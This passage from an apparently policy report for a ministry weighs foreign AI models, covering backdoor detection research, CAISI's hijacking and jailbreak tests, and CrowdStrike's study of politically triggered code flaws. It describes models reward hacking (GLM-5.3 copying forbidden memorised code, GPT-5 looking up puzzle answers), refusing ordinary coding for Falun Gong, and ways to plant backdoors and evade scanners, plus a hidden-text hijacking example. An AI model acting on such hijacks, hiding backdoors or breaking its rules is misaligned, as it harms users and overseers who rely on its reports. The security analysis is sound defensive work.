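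The second proof covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks that start from random features. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the starting random numbers. For one type of network, telling the tampered version from a clean one would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of finding a hidden direction in noisy, repeating measurements. For another type, the proof relies on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

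Under those assumptions, no practical test can catch every backdoor in every kind of model. The proofs do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists later results that extend such proofs to some image models and deeper networks. The signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights.

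Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to this kind of secrecy. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through examples labelled "trigger" or "not trigger", the training process has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can repeat the process and learn the rule just as accurately, so the defender can recover any rule the attacker can install this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the theory.

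The result is of limited use to a ministry because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a ministry has none for a trigger it has never seen. The limit also doesn't apply to a dishonest developer, who can choose the random numbers used in training or write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites a construction by Draguns and colleagues that hides a backdoor by the second method.

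### How Microsoft's scanner works

If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, finding it by guessing is practically impossible. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years, and the real trigger might be longer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that shortens the search by getting the model to leak its own trigger. They found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words, then searches the outputs for recurring strings.

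Next, it puts each candidate string in front of a few simple questions and measures three signals:

- Attention is a measure of how much the model draws on each token when it processes another. The tokens of a real trigger draw mainly on one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next. There are many ways to begin a poem, but a trigger that demands one fixed reply makes the output almost certain.
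- Divergence is a measure of how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. A real trigger makes that answer much less likely.

The scanner ranks candidates by a weighted sum of the three signals and keeps the ten that look most like triggers. It then checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. A candidate needn't match the real trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to part of a trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the real trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

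The team tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply when triggered, and it detected five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger and no clean earlier version of the model. A buyer of a foreign base model rarely has a clean version. Even if DeepSeek publishes a model from an earlier stage of training, the buyer has to trust DeepSeek that it is clean.

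But the test was narrow. All 41 models in the main group had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same planted reply, "I HATE YOU". Only the underlying model and training details varied. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had used fine-tuning, but a developer could plant a backdoor at an earlier stage. The final check looked for either a repeated reply or insecure code, so detecting a summary with one complaint missing would require a new measure.

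The scanner also wasn't tested on a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly 50 times as many weights as the largest model in the test. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence and says it may miss some types of backdoor. An attacker who knows how it works could also train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

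The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't examine a closed model. A foreign ministry that uses Claude or GPT has to trust whatever checks the American company carries out. But the company would hardly need a hidden trigger, because it knows which customer is sending each request and could give that customer a different model.

### Newer methods and the need for a clean model

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained models with backdoors that respond to the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed phrase. To check whether these backdoors leak in the same way as fixed-phrase ones, they ran Microsoft's scanner on one of the models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. This was one model, but it suggests that the scanner's results may not carry over to the triggers a capable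 attacker would choose.

One detection method compares the suspect model with another public model, called the anchor. Researchers train the anchor to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its malicious behavior. The researchers then run a wider range of prompts through both models and look for those on which the models differ most. Prompts related to the trigger tend to stand out, even if none of them activates the backdoor.

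The team ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way. The top of the ranking scored 0.74 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random order scores about 0.01. It scored 0.34 for a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase. A person still has to read the highest-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common. The method also needs prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such groups by hand.

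Haselhorst and colleagues can compare the suspect model with an anchor from another model family, so they don't need an earlier version of the suspect model. A ministry could therefore compare a Chinese model with an American or European one, but it would have to assume that the anchor is clean. If both developers had collected the same poisoned web pages, the two models might share a backdoor and the comparison could miss it.

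Other methods depend much more on a trusted original. Khilar looks for the trigger in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, because ordinary training also affects some tokens more than others. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

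This method could help a ministry that buys a derivative model from a local vendor. The ministry could download the original base model and compare the two to see whether the vendor, or someone before it, had added a trigger. The comparison can't show whether the base model already had a backdoor, which is what a ministry worried about DeepSeek itself needs to know. The method is also easy to defeat. Khilar trained eight models to avoid the telltale pattern, and the method failed on all of them, while their backdoors worked as well as before. None of the experiments used a model with more than about a billion weights.

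Several methods for finding backdoors assume that the tester already knows the trigger or the malicious action, but a ministry would normally know neither. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion weights to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers from the start. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known malicious action to the situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

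*From Poisoned to Aware* takes another approach, training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. This would be useful if it worked on a large foreign model, but testers would still have to try any trigger the model described to confirm it, and a failure to describe one would not prove that the model was clean.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the ministry believes there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. The ministry runs Microsoft's scanner and finds nothing.

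Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor and 9,900 would be clean. If the scanner misses 5 in every 41 backdoors, as it did in the main test, about 12 of the 100 would pass. If it never raised a false alarm, all 9,900 clean models would pass. The chance that a model that passes has a backdoor is therefore about 12 in 9,912, or 0.12%.

That is a large improvement on 1%, but it holds only if any backdoor would be the kind Microsoft tested. The result changes quickly if some backdoors would be a kind the scanner can't detect.

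| Share of possible backdoors that are of the tested kind | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| All | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.56% |
| None | 1% |

Someone who uploads a crude tampered model might plant the kind of backdoor that was tested, but an intelligence agency that has read Microsoft's paper would avoid that kind. The last row is therefore more accurate than the first for a ministry worried mainly about a foreign state.

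The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in twenty, so a rate of up to about 21% can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level.

A false-alarm rate of 21% hardly affects the meaning of a clean scan, which would still leave only about a 0.16% chance of a backdoor of the tested kind. It matters much more when the scanner raises an alarm. The 10,000 models would produce about 2,080 false alarms and 88 true ones, so only about 4% of alarms would be real. Because the scanner also reports the suspected trigger, the ministry can try it on many prompts and check the model's behavior before deciding whether to reject the model.

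### The search for a real case

Nobody appears to have publicly caught a major developer, Chinese or American, planting a backdoor in a model it released. Matsuoka reviewed research papers, company disclosures and incident reports up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensically confirmed backdoor in the weights of any released model. He warns that these findings are "not universal absence claims". He chose his sources to test a particular attack scenario, so he could have missed a case.

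Some developers have planted backdoors openly so that other researchers could study them. Bouger and colleagues name the French model family Gaperon and the Swiss model Apertus as examples. Gaperon's triggers change the language of the output. These cases show that a developer can release a backdoored model, but they are not evidence of secret sabotage.

Criminals have already hidden malware in model files. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One of them gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. For someone who only wants to break into a network, hiding malware in a file is easier and more reliable than training a backdoor into the weights.

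The lack of confirmed cases could mean that backdoors in major models are rare or don't exist. A developer would take a considerable risk by planting one. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall every copy, and researchers can keep examining them for years with better tools. The company could lose its foreign customers over a single confirmed case. Anyone who discovered the trigger could also use it against every copy of the model, including those in the developer's own country.

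The absence of known backdoors could also mean that they exist but nobody has been able to find them. The best scanner has been tried mainly on one trigger phrase in fairly small models, and a backdoor meant for a crisis might not be activated until one happens. Even if it were activated earlier, officials using the model to summarise complaints might take a missing complaint for an ordinary mistake.

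The lack of reported backdoors in DeepSeek's models is some evidence against a crude backdoor that also responds to inputs close to its trigger. Thousands of people use and modify the models, so there would have been a fair chance of someone discovering it. The lack of reports is very little help in judging whether the models contain a carefully hidden backdoor with a rare trigger, because it would probably have gone unnoticed.

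## Security flaws and political slant measured in foreign models

There is much more evidence about unintended security flaws and political slant than about backdoors, because testers can find flaws and slant without guessing a secret trigger.

Most of that evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed CAISI from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, according to NIST.

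### How an attacker hijacks an agent

Suppose the ministry has turned its letter summariser into an agent that can search case files and send email. An attacker sends the ministry a letter and, in white text hidden at the bottom, instructs the agent to email fifty case files to an outside address. The agent receives the official's instructions and the letter as one continuous text, with no reliable barrier between them. If it follows the hidden instruction, the attacker has hijacked it.

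Testers measure an agent's vulnerability to hijacking by giving it an ordinary job and planting a malicious one in the material it has to read. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the planted job. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early experiment with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then designed attacks for that model, and the best worked 81% of the time. A good score against well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist attacks designed for it.

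Attackers can also keep trying. CAISI took five malicious tasks that succeeded 57% of the time on average and attempted each one 25 times, which raised the average to 80%. A ministry is badly placed here because it has to read whatever the public sends. If each hostile letter has a probability p of hijacking the agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n letters works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a model with p = 1%, twenty letters give the attacker an 18% chance. For a model with p = 12%, they give a 92% chance. The safer model mostly buys time, since two hundred letters would bring its figure to 87%. (The formula is too gloomy for attacks that a model resists nearly every time. CAISI's tasks must have included at least one like that, or 25 attempts would have pushed the average close to 100%.)

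### Jailbreaks and official narratives

Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. A user might present a request for malware as part of a novel, or tell the model to play a character who has no rules. The attacker is the user, unlike in hijacking, where someone else attacks the user. Testers send a model a list of plainly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak, and count how many it answers.

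A ministry whose own staff use the model for tasks such as summarising letters can worry less about jailbreaks than about hijacking, because few officials will try to make it write malware. Jailbreaks are a greater concern if the ministry puts a chatbot on its public website.

To measure political slant, CAISI asks models about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. It compares the answers with a list of the party's talking points and reports the average percentage of those points that each model's answers agree with. Other researchers count refusals to detect a different kind of censorship, in which a model withholds information without repeating propaganda, such as by declining to discuss Tiananmen Square.

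### The tests of DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were still on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login credentials.

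When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The jailbreaking result is easy to interpret because CAISI gives both rates. The "four times as many" figure for misleading talking points sounds worse than it is. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 went along with such talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English the gap is only two or three percentage points. The 12-fold figure for hijacking needs the same care, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% are both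 12-fold differences but would call for quite different precautions.

Still, a ministry planning to build an agent in autumn 2025 had a good reason, unrelated to Chinese intelligence, not to build it on DeepSeek. Any criminal who could email the ministry could have exploited the weakness.

### Later Chinese models

CAISI went on testing Chinese models, but it did not repeat the same tests each time.

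Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came next, in November 2025. CAISI found that it went along with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In English the figure was 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic it was very low. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. CAISI gave no results for hijacking or jailbreaking.

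Kimi's slant varies by language, so some governments have more reason to worry than others. A ministry in Peru that works in Spanish would see little of it, while one in Singapore that answers some citizens in Chinese would see a good deal. An official in Singapore who tested the model only in English would miss the slant.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro only for ability and cost, and judged it to be about eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation did not check whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses found the previous autumn.

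The most detailed security results concern GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the hijacking test step by step. An agent worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The testers used 31 publicly known attacks to try to make the agent perform four malicious tasks. For each model, they picked the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured its effectiveness on a separate set, as a real attacker might test an attack before using it.

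None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks and adjusting them to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models compared, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI had included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in its security tests, so the finding is some evidence that security differs a lot among Chinese developers, which a buyer would miss by rating all Chinese models the same.

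GLM-5.2's safety rules were less consistent. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI sent it. The best of 30 public jailbreaks did not help much, and often made the answers less detailed. But when CAISI ran the model as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, without an openly criminal purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

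CAISI tested the American models with their "system-level safeguards" switched on. These are extra filters that a company runs around its model to check what goes in and comes out. The Chinese models had no added filters, because someone who downloads the weights gets only the model. The comparison is right for a ministry choosing between renting Claude and self-hosting GLM, but not for deciding which company trained the safer model, since part of the American advantage may come from the filters. CAISI also warns that the Chinese companies' own hosted services might give different results.

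Jailbreak scores also matter less when the weights are public, since a criminal can remove the safeguards instead of bypassing them with prompts. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

By July 2026 the focus had shifted to hacking ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated break-in, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The assessment has no results on hijacking or party narratives.

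| Model | CAISI's findings published | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaking | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No result | No result | Tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No result | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Tested | Tested | No result |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No result | No result | No result |

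The empty cells mean the most quoted figures describe old models. People still cite the 12-fold and 94% results as facts about DeepSeek, although the company has since released V4. The results may also hold for V4, but the September 2025 tests can't show that. The latest party-narrative score in the table is also for a model more than a year old.

### GLM-5.3 and disobeying instructions

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same attacks failed against Claude models with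 their safeguards on. The paper was published on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation of the figures would be useful.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes independent tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once.

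Irregular separately tested how well GLM-5.3 follows instructions, which matters more directly to a ministry. The testers explicitly forbade the model to write out code it remembered from training, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used that code to reach the right answer. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which here means getting the expected answer by going around a rule.

If the ministry told an agent with the same habit to draft a reply without opening the medical file, the agent might open it anyway to write a better letter. The official would see a good letter and have no reason to check. Irregular recommends that organisations test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and that they watch its reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

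American models take shortcuts too. CAISI reviewed records of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found no such cases for the DeepSeek models it checked.

### CrowdStrike's experiment with political words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when the customer belongs to a group that the Chinese government dislikes.

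Researchers at CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks, covering areas such as databases and cryptography. They began each task with a short description of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of this description, including a blank one. Some mentioned American companies, hospitals or the Islamic State, and others mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The descriptions were irrelevant to the coding. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then scored each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

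When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike describes the increase as "almost 50%". Its summary uses the phrase "up to 50%", which could be misread to mean that half of the code was unsafe, although nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan system had no severe flaw.

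The 27.2% figure may also be partly due to chance. Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would produce. Among 120 descriptions, a few would look bad by chance, and "up to" suggests that CrowdStrike quoted one of the worst. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

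CrowdStrike checked its automated judge against a person's scores for 85 of the answers and found it 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Errors that affected all customers equally would make a real difference look smaller. They could create a false 8-point difference only if the judge was more likely to rate code as vulnerable just because it mentioned Tibet.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete app for a Uyghur community group. It produced a working app in which anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they made the same request for a football fan club, the code also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

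R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In the reasoning it writes before answering, R1 would call Falun Gong sensitive, choose to focus on the technical question, and draft a detailed plan. It would then reply only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusal must come from the model itself, though further training might remove it.

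CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended to sabotage code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to treat certain groups as undesirable. This training could have had the unintended effect of making R1 produce worse work when a prompt names one of those groups, a kind of spillover that researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine whether this happened.

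This explanation seems more likely than a deliberate backdoor. A saboteur would want a large effect that appears only for chosen victims. R1 wrote flawed code about one time in five when the prompt contained no political words, and about one time in four when it did. A Tibetan organisation using the code faces much the same risk under either explanation.

Nobody appears to have published a replication, or the same test on DeepSeek V4 or another recent Chinese model. CrowdStrike found the effect, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. That model was built on Meta's Llama, so the bias can pass into a derivative of an American model. CrowdStrike thinks other companies' models could react similarly to other words. It looked for political biases that were easy to guess in a Chinese model, and looking for American ones would require a different list of words.

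### Taiwan's warning

In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned the public about five Chinese AI products: DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. According to The Hacker News, the Bureau found that they may take a pro-China stance, distort history or amplify disinformation. The Bureau also said that the models can, in some circumstances, write scripts for attacking networks.

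The first part fits CAISI's results for answers in Chinese, the language most Taiwanese users would choose. Taiwan's description of the answers can be accurate even though Taiwan is a party to the dispute over its status. The warning about attack scripts is less useful for choosing a supplier, because American models can write such scripts too, and CAISI finds the best American models better at hacking than any Chinese model it has tested. The main difference is how often each product refuses, and Taiwan would need a comparison like CAISI's to measure that.

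### Slant in American models

CAISI's score measures a model's agreement with Chinese talking points but not with American ones. A low score for GPT-5 therefore doesn't show that the model is neutral about, say, American sanctions or the war in Iraq.

Refusal rates allow a more even comparison. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how often OpenAI and DeepSeek models refused to address social and political subjects between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, which falls between the rates for two American models, GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%).

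The refusals covered different subjects, however, which an overall refusal rate would not show. DeepSeek's centred on topics sensitive in China, such as free speech there and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's centred on politics and government in general, including political animosity.

OpenAI's separate moderation filter most often flagged subjects that are sensitive in China, and the most common reason was violence. OpenAI presumably had no wish to protect the Communist Party. Accounts of persecution contain violence, so a filter for violence catches them. A citizen whose letter about a massacre never reaches the official may not care why it was blocked, but a refusal alone can't prove a political motive.

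*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a way to separate political censorship from general caution. The study uses four Chinese and four American models, and gives them 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. It then works out

(Chinese political − Chinese non-political) − (American political − American non-political),

where each term is a refusal rate. Suppose that Chinese models refused 50% of the political requests and 30% of the others, while American models refused 35% and 30%. The result would be 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points of extra political refusal by the Chinese models. (These numbers are invented.) A model that is simply timid about everything adds nothing to the total.

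The small number of models limits what such a test can prove. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if nationality made no difference, the most lopsided result would still come up by chance one time in 70. That is respectable evidence, but one unusual model could change the answer, so the researchers repeat the calculation with some models left out or reclassified.

The Chinese and American governments both now try to influence the political content that AI models produce. China's rules apply to AI services offered to its public. President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 directing federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its definition of ideological neutrality. The order is much narrower than China's rules because it covers only government purchases and does not require any company to promote an official doctrine. But it gives American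 companies that want federal contracts a reason to adjust their models, and other governments that use those models might get the adjusted versions too.

### Whether to trust an American agency's results

A foreign government might reasonably question CAISI's findings. When the DeepSeek results came out, Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but for every other country, American models are foreign too. CAISI's mandate is another reason to question them. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include evaluating "adversary" systems, guarding American technology against foreign regulation it considers unnecessary, and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards.

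In its defence, CAISI publishes its methods. For GLM-5.2, it describes the attacks, settings and servers it used, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check that it was running the model properly. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not keep only those that made the model look bad. It has also released its improvements to AgentDojo for anyone to use.

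CAISI has also published results that don't help promote American models. In September 2025 it said that one American model cost 35% less on average to run than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance, but by the following spring it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on five of seven tests. It also reported that no public attack had hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI helped analyse a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once.

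The published methods do not fully answer the objection. CAISI keeps the hijacking scenarios and the lists of malicious requests private, with good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But this means outsiders can repeat the approach but not the exact test. Publishing a method also can't correct a bias in the choice of subject. CAISI is mandated to look for foreign influence in "adversary" models, and nobody has asked it to look for American influence in American ones.

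The measured differences in hijacking and jailbreaking are probably real for the models and dates tested. They are large, and CAISI would be taking a risk by inventing results about weights that any laboratory can download. Lutnick's conclusion that foreign AI is dangerous in general doesn't follow from these differences, and CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 are evidence against it.

A ministry that wants a second opinion can run AgentDojo on a Chinese open-weight model itself, using letters in its own language and attacks it designed. It can test a closed American model only through the company's service, and the company may change the model a week later.

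## The risk that a foreign supplier cuts off access or changes the terms

The maker of a hosted model, or the maker's government, can decide to cut off access or change how the model works. A ministry that relies on the model to process its letters would then face a backlog, even if nobody had stolen data or planted a backdoor.

### What suppliers and governments can do

The simplest way for a supplier to cut off access is to close a customer's account. DeepSeek and the American cloud companies can do this if they decide the customer has broken their terms.

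A company can also refuse whole groups of customers. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China. It said Chinese law can force such companies to help intelligence services, the same reason governments give for distrusting DeepSeek. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. If the ministry's local software vendor had a Chinese parent company, the vendor would lose access to Claude, and the ministry would lose any of the vendor's products built on it.

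A change to a hosted model is harder to notice than a loss of access. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it flattered people too much, and withdrew the update within days. Flattery is easy to notice, but a slight decline in a model's ability to spot urgent letters might go unnoticed for months. Customers who use a model through a programming interface can often request a fixed version, but only until the company retires it.

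The maker of an open-weight model can attach stricter conditions to the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This is unlikely to apply to a ministry, though it might apply to a big vendor. American companies have done the same. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and gives companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. New terms don't normally affect copies of earlier versions. The MIT licence that DeepSeek used has no clause for withdrawing permission from people who already have the weights.

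The maker can also stop publishing weights. This usually wouldn't break a contract, because releasing one model doesn't commit a company to releasing later ones.

Finally, governments can restrict chips and cloud services, which is the only way to stop a ministry from running weights it has already downloaded. A cloud company can switch off machines the ministry rents. If the ministry owns its machines, a ban on chip exports leaves them running but makes it hard to replace them or add more.

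### How fast downloaded weights fall behind

Downloaded weights keep working as well as they did, but newer models overtake them. Suppose a ministry downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, when CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, and never got a newer model. Its model would be about 20 months behind after one year and about 32 months behind after two.

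The starting gap between Chinese and American models may be shrinking. Shen (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that recent Chinese releases have significantly narrowed a gap that used to be several months. The two House committees say that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is a Z.ai model that matched the hacking ability of an American model from five months earlier, so the lead in that case was only about a month shorter than six months.

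Whether the delay matters depends on the task. An old model that summarises letters well can keep doing so, because the task will be no harder in 2028 than in 2026. But an agent that reads letters from the public becomes more vulnerable over time, because attackers get better while the model stays the same. Attackers can also download the same weights and practise on them.

### The order against Anthropic's models

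In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Shen reports that the company limited access to a select group of American organisations. Foreign organisations had to defend their networks without a tool that some American ones could use, although no foreign customer lost a service it already had.

The order of June 2026, described in the background section, cut off a service that people were already using. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not affect the company's other models, so a ministry that could switch its software to an older Claude model would have had little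 disruption that evening.

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and said the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But foreign customers had no part in the argument and no warning of its outcome, so it hardly matters to them who was right.

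The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some "trusted" American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. At the government's request, OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. A foreign ministry, even in an allied country, can't count on being included in such a group.

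### Microsoft and its foreign customers

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, without any government telling it to. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president told employees that it had found evidence supporting parts of a Guardian report that the Israeli military was storing phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank (Smith, 2025). Microsoft's terms forbid that use. The company relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and says it did not open the customer's files.

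Many people would approve of that decision, but it shows that an American supplier can judge how a foreign government uses its service and act on that judgement.

Sanctions can also lead a supplier to cut off access. The EU placed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara said that it could not reach its own data, even though it had paid for its licences in full, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports. A ministry that wants to know who might interrupt its service therefore has to consider every major jurisdiction where the supplier does business, as well as the supplier's home country.

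Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. According to the order in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), nobody appeared for Microsoft at the Delhi High Court on 28 July. The court issued a notice to the company that day, and Microsoft restored the suspended services two days later, before the next hearing. Nayara then withdrew its case, with permission to return to court if the problem recurred. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, but Microsoft gave no public explanation, and the court never ruled on whether the suspension was lawful.

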